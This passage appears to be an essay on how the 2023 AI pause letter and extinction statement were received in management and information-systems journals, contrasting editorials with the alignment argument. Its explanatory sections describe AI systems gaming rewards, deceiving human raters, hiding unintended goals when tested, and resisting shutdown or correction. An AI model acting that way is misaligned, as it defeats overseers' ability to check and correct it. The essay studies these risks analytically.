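# How warnings of AI catastrophe entered management and information systems research after 2023

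## The warnings of 2023 and the business publications they reached

In 2023 two public statements brought AI researchers' long-standing worries about alignment and loss of control to a general audience. Alignment concerns whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction. Company executives signed both, and business magazines reported the second within a day. Academic journals publish much more slowly, including those in management and in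 information systems (IS), the business-school discipline that studies how organisations build, adopt and govern computing.

Neither text contains the argument behind the warning. Researchers had set it out elsewhere, including in papers that the Future of Life Institute cited in a footnote to its letter.

### How people could lose control of an AI system

Developers cannot write down everything that people want from an AI system, so they train it on something they can measure. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey for general readers, calls this measure a proxy. Its first example is from Hanoi, where French officials offered a reward for every rat tail in 1902, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course.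 The agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set its own on fire and never finished the race, yet it scored more points than it could have by following the course.

Human judgement is also a proxy. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), cited in the letter's footnote, describes an agent trained this way to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the human raters as if it had grasped the ball. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a similar case in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better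 at answering correctly.

A system can learn the wrong goal even from a good reward. In another experiment in that report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Ngo and colleagues give the example of an agent that earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting more than it had boxes to open. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and Ngo and colleagues distinguish it from incompetence. A better model of how the world works would help an agent that is incompetent in a new setting, but it would make an agent with the wrong goal better at pursuing that goal.

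The error also becomes harder to find as systems grow more capable. A more capable system can use information about its own circumstances, including signs that it is being tested, an ability researchers call situational awareness. Supervisors can penalise only the bad behaviour they notice, so training may produce a system that behaves better or one that misbehaves in ways they miss, and they may be unable to tell which from the outside. Outputs also become harder to check as they grow longer and more complex.

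The last difficulty is correcting a system once it is running. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine built only to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so staying on serves even that trivial goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference also serve almost any goal. A capable system with an unintended goal might therefore resist correction, unlike an oil spill. If it succeeds, the result is loss of control. Misalignment alone does not guarantee that result, since developers might contain a misaligned system with good enough safeguards.

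Loss of control also has a passive form, in which organisations hand over so many decisions to AI that human oversight stops working. Companies could cause this even if no AI system deceived anyone. The 2023 warnings were mainly about the active form.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 recent studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", but stress that this grades the quality and direction of the evidence and does not estimate probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory, and the systems dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Three of the six authors list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. If anything, this makes their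 cautious verdict more credible, since any bias one might suspect would be towards overstating the risk.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some specialists think outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible, while others expect that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. In February 2026, the report described early signs of the relevant capabilities, though below the level that loss of control would require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, contains the same judgement.

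### The pause letter

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), bears the date 22 March 2023, although Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, dates the signing to 29 March. Its central demand was specific:

- All AI laboratories should immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months.
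- The pause should be public and verifiable, and it should include all key actors.
- If the laboratories could not put a pause in place quickly, governments should step in and impose a moratorium.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

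The demand concerned frontier training, meaning the training of systems more capable than any that exist. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would bind very few developers and would not affect products already on the market. A bank or retailer could therefore have kept using GPT-4. The institute also suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a workable measure of a system's power.

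By 31 March, the institute had counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the letter's signatories, and its website now shows 31,810 signatures in total. The early counts may be too high, because pranksters added false names before the institute tightened its checks. Some genuine signatories also told journalists that they agreed with the letter only in part.

The reasons for the pause were much broader than the demand itself. They took the form of four questions: whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and untruth; whether people should automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones; whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them; and "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" AI can spread propaganda and cause unemployment without being misaligned. For example, a chatbot that writes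 propaganda on request is doing what its user intends.

The same mixture runs through the letter's longer list of policies. Tracking large pools of computing power bears on frontier training, while watermarks help people tell real content from synthetic, and well-funded institutions would help them cope with economic disruption. The footnote cites Ngo's paper alongside a study of how language models might affect the labour market. The letter comes closest to describing the mechanism in its remark that developers were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". A manager could read the whole letter, agree with it, and come away thinking mainly about fake news and job losses.

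### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement whose signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large and widespread harm, and extinction is its extreme case. The term existential risk covers extinction and permanent collapse.

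The statement did not include a call for a pause or any other policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said this was deliberate. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, quotes him as not wanting to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which he thought would dilute the message. According to a preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces in part, the aim was to open up discussion of risks that people found difficult to raise.

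The signatories differed as well. Few people at the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. The statement did not require signatories to stop training new models. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, Meyer (2023) suggested that the lack of detail attracted the executives because signing advertised the power of their technology and committed them to nothing. He offered this as his own interpretation and had no evidence of their motives.

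The statement's lack of a mechanism matters as much as its lack of a remedy, because loss of control is only one of the ways people have proposed that AI might lead to extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks into four groups: malicious use, competitive races, accidents in organisations, and "rogue AIs" that pursue goals against human interests. Only the last is the argument about alignment. In *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, published in the magazine *Entrepreneur*, Bova (2023) recounted that when a reporter asked Hendrycks about the statement, the dangers he listed included AI-designed bioweapons. An author who cites the statement may have any of these risks in mind, or none in particular.

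### Journals, magazines and their delays

The information systems (IS) field has a fairly clear set of leading journals. The Association for Information Systems' *Senior Scholars' List of Premier Journals*, which senior members last revised in February 2023, contains eleven titles, including *MIS Quarterly*, *Information Systems Research* and the *Journal of Management Information Systems* (JMIS). The list is meant to make tenure and promotion decisions more consistent, so academics have strong reasons to publish in these journals. It leaves out multidisciplinary journals, so a search of only these eleven would miss part of what IS scholars wrote.

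Most readers of information systems journals are academics, though the editors hope to reach others too. The *Journal of Management Information Systems*'s *About this journal* gives its audience as researchers and "practitioners and executives managing the information resource". Management journals such as the *Academy of Management Journal* and *Organization Science* also mainly serve scholars of organisations, strategy and work.

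Both kinds of journal are slow. Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, measured the time from submission to publication for 2,700 papers in 135 journals. The average was 18 months in business and economics, twice the figure for chemistry. Selective business and management journals often require several rounds of review and revision. On SciRev, a website where researchers report their experience of peer review, manuscripts in economics, business and law spend an average of 25 weeks with the journal, compared with 14 in the natural sciences. The 25-week figure is lower than the 18-month average because it excludes the months authors spend revising.

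At the 18-month average, a paper submitted on the date of the pause letter would have appeared in September 2024. This estimate is rough because Björk and Solomon's data are more than a decade old, delays vary widely within a single journal, and publishers now post accepted papers online before the printed issue (JMIS takes 66 days on average). Still, a shortage of research articles about the warnings in 2023 does not show that scholars were indifferent. Editors can publish editorials without this delay.

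Magazines for managers have no such delay. *Fortune* published Meyer's article on the day of the extinction statement, and *Entrepreneur* followed the next day. *Harvard Business Review* and *MIT Sloan Management Review* fall between these magazines and academic journals. Academics and consultants write for them, but editors choose and shape the articles for practising managers. Both publish faster than journals and have more space for advice than for argument.

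### Four questions to ask of any text

An article can mention extinction in its first line and then discuss something else. Readers can judge how much of the original argument a text contains by checking for four things: the cause of the harm, its mechanism, its scale and a proposed remedy. The 2023 statements themselves cover these unevenly.

| | Loss-of-control argument | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
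|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A system with a goal its developers did not intend | A race between laboratories; propaganda, automation and uncontrollable systems | "AI", without further detail |
| Mechanism | Growing capability makes the wrong goal harder to detect and correct | Barely stated; cited research supplies it | None |
| Scale | Very large, up to extinction | Society and humanity | Extinction |
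| Remedy | Solve alignment before systems become more capable | A pause in frontier training, audits, regulation | A global priority, with no measure attached |

A text counts as taking up the argument if it keeps all four parts. The remedy counts as kept if it targets how developers train or release the most capable systems, whether through a pause, a legal limit or research on alignment. This invented sentence would qualify: "Training can give an AI system goals that nobody intended, and a capable enough system could hide them until no government can shut it down, so laboratories should stop building larger systems until outside auditors can rule this out."

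A text reframes the argument if it replaces one or more of the parts, as in another invented sentence: "A pricing system that we reward for quarterly margin may learn to mislead the managers who check it, so the board should commission an annual audit." This keeps the cause and the mechanism, but reduces the scale to one company's losses and makes the company's board responsible for the remedy instead of the AI laboratory. The audit may be excellent advice for the company, but it would do nothing about a laboratory that trains a system no one can stop.

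When a warning is diluted, only a mention of it remains, as in this third invented sentence: "With experts warning that AI could end humanity, no firm can afford to be without an AI strategy." The sentence uses the warning to make an unrelated recommendation seem urgent, and if anything the advice encourages faster adoption.

The questions test for content rather than agreement, because a critic can state all four parts accurately in order to reject them. They also help avoid confusion over the word "alignment", which in IS research has for decades meant the fit between a company's computing and its business strategy. An article with the word in its title may therefore have nothing to do with the goals an AI system pursues.

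## What editorials in information systems journals said about the warnings

Editors of information systems (IS) journals could respond to the warnings of 2023 within weeks, because editorials skip the long wait for peer review. Some scholars were writing about ChatGPT even before the pause letter. *So what if ChatGPT wrote it?* (Dwivedi, Kshetri and colleagues, 2023) collected 43 contributions from experts in IS, marketing, education, nursing and other fields. The *International Journal of Information Management* received and accepted the paper on 1 March 2023 and put it online on 11 March, eleven days before the date on the letter.

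The abstract lists the dangers the contributors saw: disruption to established practices, threats to privacy and security, bias, misuse and misinformation. They disagreed about whether the use of ChatGPT should be restricted or regulated by law. They were debating a finished product, whereas the pause letter was about training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

This list is a useful baseline because IS scholars were already worried about misinformation, bias and privacy before the pause letter. An editorial that covers only these risks is therefore no evidence that the letter influenced anyone. The letter also raised the danger of propaganda, so a reader could easily mistake a later editorial about misinformation for a response to it. An editorial that discusses loss of control, extinction or a halt to frontier training would be better evidence of influence.

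No one appears to have published a count of how often IS journals use such terms, so the evidence has to come from individual editorials and agenda papers, in which senior scholars propose what the field should study next.

### Risks to research and to work

Many IS editors first asked what generative AI would do to their own profession. In *The Janus Effect of Generative AI* (2023), Susarla, Gopal and colleagues advised readers of *Information Systems Research* on how to use it in their studies, and tested it themselves. When they asked ChatGPT to criticise a published study of employees' security behaviour, it described a survey the researchers had never run and a second organisation they had never studied. They also showed two security researchers on the journal's board a literature review that ChatGPT had written, and one of them found it useless as a review.

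The risks they listed match these tests: biased training data, invented facts, breaches of intellectual property and shallow scholarship. They wrote nothing about extinction, losing control of AI systems or pausing development. They called "ceding control" a mistake, but by this they meant letting ChatGPT write the paper. They were following the public debate, since they cited a *New York Times* column from the week of the pause letter and mentioned talk of an "AI arms race". But the pessimist they disagreed with was the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had called ChatGPT "basically high-tech plagiarism".

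The same journal returned to the subject in 2025 with *Inventing with Machines*, an editorial about AI that can suggest hypotheses, run analyses and draft papers. Its opening concerns include unreliable evidence, an advantage for well-funded universities, more uniform research and fewer jobs for research assistants. It uses "align" more loosely than AI safety researchers do, for every way of adapting a language model to a task, from rewording a prompt to further training. One of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the editorial says brings a model's outputs closer to human preferences. Safety researchers also see this method as a source of misalignment, because the simulated claw trained with it fooled its human raters.

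The *Journal of the Association for Information Systems* published fifteen editorials on generative AI in its first issue of 2024. Eight of the titles in the contents list, *Generative AI and Knowledge Work*, concern peer review or academic publishing, and none mentions safety, control or catastrophe. *Navigating Generative Artificial Intelligence Promises and Perils for Knowledge and Creative Work* (Benbya, Strich and Tamm, 2024) covers more than universities, but its title limits the perils to those for knowledge and creative work.

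*Information and Organization*, another journal in the field, published a 2023 editorial titled "Risk and the future of AI", whose subtitle lists algorithmic bias, data colonialism and marginalisation. The editorial proposes a "relational risk perspective", according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The dark side of AI*. Barrett, a professor of information systems who co-wrote the editorial, explains that AI may do good or harm depending on how people develop and experience it in different social settings. Researchers who take this view will study who builds a system and who suffers from it. The loss-of-control argument instead starts from a goal that the system acquired in training, which could be dangerous whoever owned the system.

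### Extinction as an extreme view

At least one of the fifteen JAIS editorials mentioned extinction. In *The Societal Impacts of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Sabherwal and Grover (2024) describe a debate that swings between visions of unprecedented productivity and "dystopian fears of humanity's demise". They find both extremes too simple and expect the effects to emerge gradually as people experiment with the technology. They think the outcome depends on whether AI replaces workers or assists them, whether digital content still matches physical reality, and whether people keep their own "bounded rationality", the economists' term for reasoning with limited time and information.

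Tidmore, Sabherwal and Grover (2024) give more of their reasoning in *Not Just Good vs. Evil*, a summary from their own university. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects that superhuman AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, and a technology executive who hopes AI will bring greater benefits than all earlier science. They then recall that when railways were new, some people feared the speed would melt passengers' bodies, and that in 1877 a contributor to the *New York Times* expected the telephone to turn the public into heaps of jelly. Tidmore and colleagues conclude that the truth about trains and telephones lay between the optimists' and pessimists' views.

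Taking a middle position is a weak argument about AI, because the middle moves whenever someone picks new extremes. In 2023, Susarla and her co-authors placed themselves between enthusiasts and a critic of plagiarism. A year later, the pessimistic extreme was human extinction, and the middle had moved with it. Neither middle position came from examining the pessimist's arguments.

As a further reason for doubt, Tidmore and colleagues write that generative AI has no consciousness or intentions and cannot act unless someone controls it. They trace the fear of a machine with a mind of its own to Hollywood. But the loss-of-control argument does not depend on AI being conscious. OpenAI's boat-racing agent pursued points in a way its developers had not intended, and it did not need to be conscious to do so.

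Sabherwal and Grover believe that society is on a "knife's edge" and that wrong decisions now could have cascading effects. However, the harms they describe are job losses, a flood of fake content and entrenched stereotypes, and their remedies are tools that assist workers and regulation of AI-generated content. They mention extinction only to reject the idea, and they do not explain how AI could cause it. This counts as dilution on the four-question test, although they do not use the warning to make their own concerns seem more urgent.

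The clear exception was *Editorial Introduction* (Zwass, 2024), published later that year in the *Journal of Management Information Systems*. Zwass raised the possibility of a "singularity", in which AI matches human intelligence and then improves itself beyond it. He added that even without one, widely accessible autonomous systems whose power is growing fast could pose "existential threats to humanity". He referred readers to a newly published statement by 25 leaders of AI research and practice about managing extreme risks. He asked IS scholars to consider where they could help, but did not call for a pause.

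Zwass's editorial keeps the full scale of the original argument but less of its other parts. Zwass attributes the danger to power, autonomy and wide access, and does not mention goals that developers never intended. Self-improvement explains how a system could become very capable, but not why people would be unable to correct it. His remedy is "containment", a term broad enough to cover alignment research and many other measures. The editorial reframes the original argument, but stays much closer to it than the other editorials do. He then introduces the papers in the issue, whose subjects include fake news, cloud security, crowdfunding and online shopping. One paper, a study of trust, examines how far users can control the goals and values in an AI system.

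Three of these editorials, including his, compare AI to Janus, the Roman god with two faces. The comparison fits a tool that people can use well or badly better than it fits a system that pursues a goal none of its users chose. This may be one reason why editors who use the comparison seldom discuss the possibility of such a system.

### "High-risk" AI and the values of organisations

*High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Sunyaev, Benlian and colleagues, 2025) brought together contributions from a panel at a German IS conference for the journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering*. "High-risk" is a legal term from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four risk classes. The high-risk class covers systems that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software for medical diagnosis, and is much broader than catastrophic risk.

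The contributors mostly examine conflicts between goals within a single organisation. For example, a bank that makes its lending model fairer may lose some accuracy in predicting defaults. The word "catastrophic" appears in a passage about faulty algorithms that control energy supplies, next to an example of trading errors that cost several hundred million dollars. The Future of Life Institute is cited only for the contents of the AI Act.

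The section on human oversight comes closer to the concerns of safety researchers, who worry that people will be unable to check the work of more capable systems. The Act requires that people be able to monitor a high-risk system and intervene. Sunyaev and colleagues report a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI outperformed people alone in almost 85% of cases, but outperformed the AI alone in only 42%. A doctor who adds nothing to a system's diagnoses may not be able to catch its mistakes. Unlike the safety researchers, however, Sunyaev and colleagues attribute the problem to people's tendency to trust machines too much, and do not suggest that the system might be pursuing goals other than the intended ones.

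In September 2025 the four editors of the *Journal of Information Technology* sorted the risks of AI into three types in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025). Functional risks come from the technology itself and include bias, opacity and attacks that deceive a system. Structural risks affect society through disinformation, unemployment and the dominance of a few firms. Relational risks come from unequal power and knowledge, for example when a developer withholds information about its training data.

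Currie and colleagues' editorial about the regulation of AI risks mentions neither extinction nor people losing control of an AI system. The omission of loss of control is more significant here than in guidance on writing papers, because an editorial on regulation is a natural place to discuss it. The editors warn that the time to act is running short as systems "edge closer to artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. They observe that developers cannot fully anticipate how their systems will evolve, and their table comparing national rules includes thresholds of computing power for American regulation. These points are parts of the safety argument, but the editors never connect them. The only pause mentioned in the editorial is a pause of the AI Act, which 44 European technology executives requested in June 2025.

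*Value-Centric AI* (Richter, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 editorial in *Business & Information Systems Engineering*, comes closest to the original mechanism. It points out that a system can perform well and "still optimise the wrong proxy", which is also the problem in the examples of the rat tails and the boat race. The editorial's own example is a hiring system that ranks candidates by their similarity to past successful employees, when the organisation also wants to offer fair access to jobs.

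Richter and colleagues keep the mechanism of the catastrophe argument but apply it to harms on a smaller scale, which is a clear case of reframing. They fear that nobody will be clearly accountable for decisions, that professionals will lose the skills they need to challenge AI, and that the public will stop accepting the results as legitimate. They call for "directional alignment", meaning that a system should serve the organisation's intended goals and values as well as narrow performance targets. This is close to alignment in the safety sense, except that the organisation using the system sets the goals. Their remedies include override rights, conditions for stopping a system and contracts that a firm can leave. A company would benefit from all of these, but they depend on the system stopping when someone tells it to.

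### The argument from hype

The most developed reply to the extinction statement in these journals is *Prediction, hype, and fear* (Willcocks, Currie and colleagues, 2026), which the same four editors of the *Journal of Information Technology* published in June 2026. It quotes the statement in full and treats it as the latest in a long series of similar claims.

The editors write that for more than fifty years the media have met each advance in computing with hype or fear. Enthusiasts expect a new technology to arrive quickly and do good, while pessimists expect it to destroy jobs, privacy or even humanity. The editors argue that both camps share an "unprecedented digital future motif", a conviction that this technology is unlike any before it. Vendors and journalists said the same about blockchain and the metaverse. The editors think IS researchers should avoid both camps and study the technology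 in detail.

They support this with evidence about failed forecasts. The Hype Cycle, a model the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995, shows expectations of a technology rising to a peak, collapsing and then recovering as firms learn to use it. An analysis in *The Economist* found that only a fifth of technologies follow this path, and that 60% of those that collapse never recover. In a 2016 study, Dedehayir and Steinert estimated that the technologies they examined would take almost 22 years on average to complete a cycle, whereas Gartner expected five to eight.

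Companies have also been slow to benefit from AI. Willcocks and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 78% of organisations used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 1% of leaders called their companies fully mature in using it. In another study from that year, 95% of organisations had seen no return from generative AI. Most of the money has gone into building the technology. Four large American firms spent more than $250 billion on this in 2025, mainly on infrastructure.

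The editors next discuss the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. For three years people feared a massive computer shutdown at the turn of the century, and publishers sold survival handbooks. The editors recall that very little happened on the day. They conclude that how people perceive a risk depends on public attention as well as the risk's likelihood and impact. They call the emotional response that magnifies this perception "outrage", a term they borrow from Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication.

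The editors respond to the extinction statement by stressing continuity, arguing that organisations depend on old systems and can absorb only so much change at once. They add that population change, climate and war may shape the future more than computing does. They cite Atkinson and Moschella (2024), who consider most fears about AI speculative and many of them manageable, and argue that the inventions of 1900 to 1960 changed society more than anything since. The editors conclude that today's anxiety often reflects a bias towards recent events.

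They associate talk of an "existential techno-apocalypse" with the rise of generative AI, but one survey they cite as evidence dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. In that survey, over 80% of responding members of Scientists for Global Responsibility already saw a medium to high chance of things going badly wrong with AI, so excitement about ChatGPT cannot explain their concern.

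### Four lenses and two blind spots

The most useful part of the perspective is its proposal to separate four questions that people tend to treat as one. Willcocks and colleagues complain that people in public debate treat progress in capability as proof of adoption, adoption as proof of value, and value as proof of unstoppable consequences for society. They advise researchers to choose one main "lens" and use at most two others as background. The lenses also help in understanding the loss-of-control argument, which depends on some of them much more than on others.

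| Lens | The editors' question | What the loss-of-control argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can a system do, and where does it fail? | A future system able to hide an unintended goal and resist correction |
| Adoption | Who uses it, and what speeds or slows its spread? | Very little, since a laboratory could lose control of a system before selling it |
| Value | Who gains, how much, when and at what cost? | Only enough hope of profit to keep investors paying for training |
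| Consequence | What wider effects follow, intended or not? | Very large harm, up to extinction |

The editors do not follow their own advice when they discuss extinction. Failed pilots, old computer systems and limited capacity for change all belong to the adoption and value lenses. They are good reasons to doubt that AI will transform the average insurer by next year, but they have little bearing on what a laboratory's most capable systems could do, and the pause letter was about those systems. The editors present heavy spending on infrastructure as a sign of hype, but it also pays for frontier training.

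They then name two dangers that researchers have neglected, which they call "blind spots". The first is "bad actors with AI", which Hendrycks and colleagues call malicious use. They find that IS journals have published little on AI-assisted fraud, deepfakes that trick employees, automated hacking tools, stolen models or influence campaigns. They ask how companies should detect such attacks and how auditing must change when both attacker and defender use automation.

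The other blind spot is "over-dependence on imperfect AI". Individuals, organisations and whole societies may come to rely on systems that are brittle, opaque or biased, and discover the damage only when it is hard to reverse. Willcocks and colleagues want to know where dependence is growing fastest, how organisations notice when an automated decision has silently failed, and which safeguards keep other options open. This risk closely resembles the passive form of loss of control. The editors take it seriously, though in the same article they treat talk of extinction as part of a cycle of hype.

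The editorial does not discuss the possibility that an AI system could actively work against its developers' intentions. Doubts about AI's progress cannot explain the omission, because the editorial introduces both blind spots as dangers that would matter if AI *does* deliver on its potential. Its checklist of AI's imperfections includes "brittle", "hackable" and "amoral" but has no entry for pursuing the wrong goal. Of the dangers that safety researchers describe, the journal's research agenda now includes misuse and dependence but not misalignment.

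### False alarms and Y2K

A history of false alarms is relevant evidence, but only as a starting point. The editors themselves recommend Bayes' theorem to IS researchers. Under the theorem, the odds that a claim is true after new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one in a hundred past warnings of technological disaster came true, so the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the laboratory evidence of deceptive AI systems is ten times more likely if loss of control is a real danger than if it is not. The odds become 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%.

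Both numbers are invented, and a sceptic could choose smaller ones, but past scares determine only the first. Willcocks and colleagues never estimate the second, which would require examining the evidence on proxies, deception and resistance to correction. Extinction is so large a harm that even a small final probability would be a reason to act.

The historical record of extinction warnings is also distorted, because no one would be alive to look back if one had come true. Every past warning of human extinction will therefore turn out to have been either false or averted, even if some were well founded. This objection does not apply to smaller disasters, where people survive to record that a warning was right.

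The editors' evidence includes important changes that forecasters missed as well as predicted changes that never came. They criticise the Hype Cycle for missing most of the key technologies that firms adopted after 2000, and note that some technologies advance "when no one is looking". Zwass drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He accepted that AI might be high on the hype curve, but remembered people saying that about the internet and the web, which then changed the world.

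Y2K is a poor example of a false alarm. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so some software would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers could find the fault in the code and demonstrate its effects. The editors do not discuss the years and very large sums that governments and companies spent correcting it. If those repairs prevented serious failures, the New Year was quiet because people acted on the warning.

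People disagree about how much the repairs achieved. Sceptics point out that some countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Others reply that these countries depended less on old software and benefited from products that suppliers had already fixed. Both may be right, since some of the spending was probably wasteful and some probably kept banks and utilities running. Either way, the calm on the day is not enough to show whether the warning was sound, which can only be judged by examining the fault and the repairs.

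The comparison between Y2K and AI is also less reassuring than it looks. Y2K had a known date and a fault that ordinary programmers could find and fix. Developers have no comparable way to find and correct an unintended goal in a trained AI system.

### How the claims about capability have held up

The editors' scepticism depends partly on their view of the technology. Willcocks and colleagues call today's systems "weak AI", agree with a description of them as "a domain-specific illusion of intelligent behavior", and say they are very far from general human intelligence. Nine months earlier the same four people had described AI as edging closer to general human intelligence, and they do not explain why their view changed.

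Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described the results of October 2026 in a post titled *The Mathocalypse*. OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

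"Illusion" is the wrong word for a system that can prove theorems, because a proof is either correct or not. "Domain-specific" is easier to defend, since mathematics is unusual in having answers a computer can check, and proving a theorem does not demonstrate an ability to run a company or escape its control. But the confident claim that AI is "very far" from general intelligence needed better support than a historical pattern, and it looked much weaker within four months.

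The editors have a strong case, even without relying on Y2K or a low opinion of AI. The extinction statement does not explain how AI would cause extinction, so a reader can judge it only by who signed it, and some signatories run companies that sell AI. It is therefore reasonable to look at how earlier claims by technology vendors turned out.

By their lenses, anyone who repeats the warning can also fairly be asked for evidence of each step in it. Even a very capable system would have to acquire a harmful goal, escape notice, resist correction and find some way to cause damage on an enormous scale, and evidence that a system can acquire a harmful goal does not show that it could cause such damage. Uuk and colleagues examined the research on such behaviour in 2026 and found no strong grounds for expecting it outside the laboratory. Fraud and over-reliance are easier to study now, and IS researchers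 have the right training to study them. Willcocks and colleagues also include how real the existential threats are in their closing list of unresolved questions.

This is a good reason to ask the people giving the warning to be specific, but a much weaker reason to set the warning aside, because researchers had already published the missing mechanism, some of it in work that the pause letter cites.

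### Whose views these are

Editors select reviewers, commission special issues and decide what to publish, so their opinions matter more to a field than those of most scholars. When Willcocks and colleagues invite papers on hype, bad actors and over-dependence, researchers who need to publish learn which topics will be welcome. The call does not exclude work on misalignment, but an author would have to justify the topic with little support from the journal's agenda.

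The editorials express the opinions of a fairly small group of senior academics who often work together, so fewer people hold these views than the number of editorials suggests. The same four editors wrote both pieces in the *Journal of Information Technology*. The four scholars who advised readers of *Information Systems Research* in 2023 also wrote one of the fifteen JAIS editorials. Grover contributed to the ChatGPT collection and also wrote about society's "knife's edge".

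Some editorials also had no reason to mention the warnings because their topics, such as how to write literature reviews, were unrelated to human extinction. The editorials on regulation, society and the future of technology are better evidence, because the subject was relevant and the editors either left it out or responded by pointing to history. Even these do not establish what most IS researchers think, and they are not evidence of what managers think, because managers did not write them and are a small part of their readership.

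## Theory papers that treat alignment as a problem between a principal and an agent

Theory papers, unlike editorials, have to explain how a danger would come about. Some management and IS scholars writing about AI took their explanation from agency theory, the economic theory of how a principal gets an agent with other interests and better information to act for the principal. The theory is attractive because it deals with an agent who accepts a task, pursues something else and conceals it, which is close to what safety researchers fear from a misaligned AI system.

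Computer scientists use "agent" for a system that acts with some independence, and economists use it for a person or firm that acts on another's behalf. A chatbot that can issue refunds to a retailer's customers is an agent in both senses.

### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists developed the theory in the 1970s, and their standard case is a company's shareholders and its executives. The shareholders want the company to become more valuable. An executive may prefer a larger empire or a higher salary, and knows far more than the shareholders about how the business runs day to day. Problems arise from the combination of different interests and private knowledge, either of which would do little harm alone. *Agency Theory*, a guide from Newcastle University, separates what the principal does not know before signing a contract from what goes wrong afterwards.

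Before agreeing to a contract, the principal may not know what kind of agent they are hiring. Economists call the result adverse selection and usually illustrate it with George Akerlof's market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are faulty and buyers do not, so buyers offer only an average price, owners of good cars withdraw, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. Buyers can respond by screening, for example by paying a mechanic to inspect the car, and sellers can signal quality, as job applicants do with a degree.

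After the contract is signed, the principal may not see what the agent does, which creates moral hazard. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2024) gives the example of project managers who must meet a schedule and work mostly unsupervised. They may deliver poor software on time. Their employer can monitor them or change their incentives with a bonus tied to user satisfaction.

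Each remedy costs money. A column on AI agents in the Indian business newspaper *Mint* defined "agency costs" to include spending on supervision and contract design as well as direct losses. A sensible principal stops adding audits once the next one would cost more than it saves, and so accepts that some misbehaviour will remain. This is reasonable for padded expenses, but the same reasoning is much harder to apply to a risk of extinction.

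### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Researchers compared AI systems to hired agents before the warnings of 2023. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), by a computer scientist and a professor of law and economics, starts with the example of a boat-racing agent that scored points without finishing the race.

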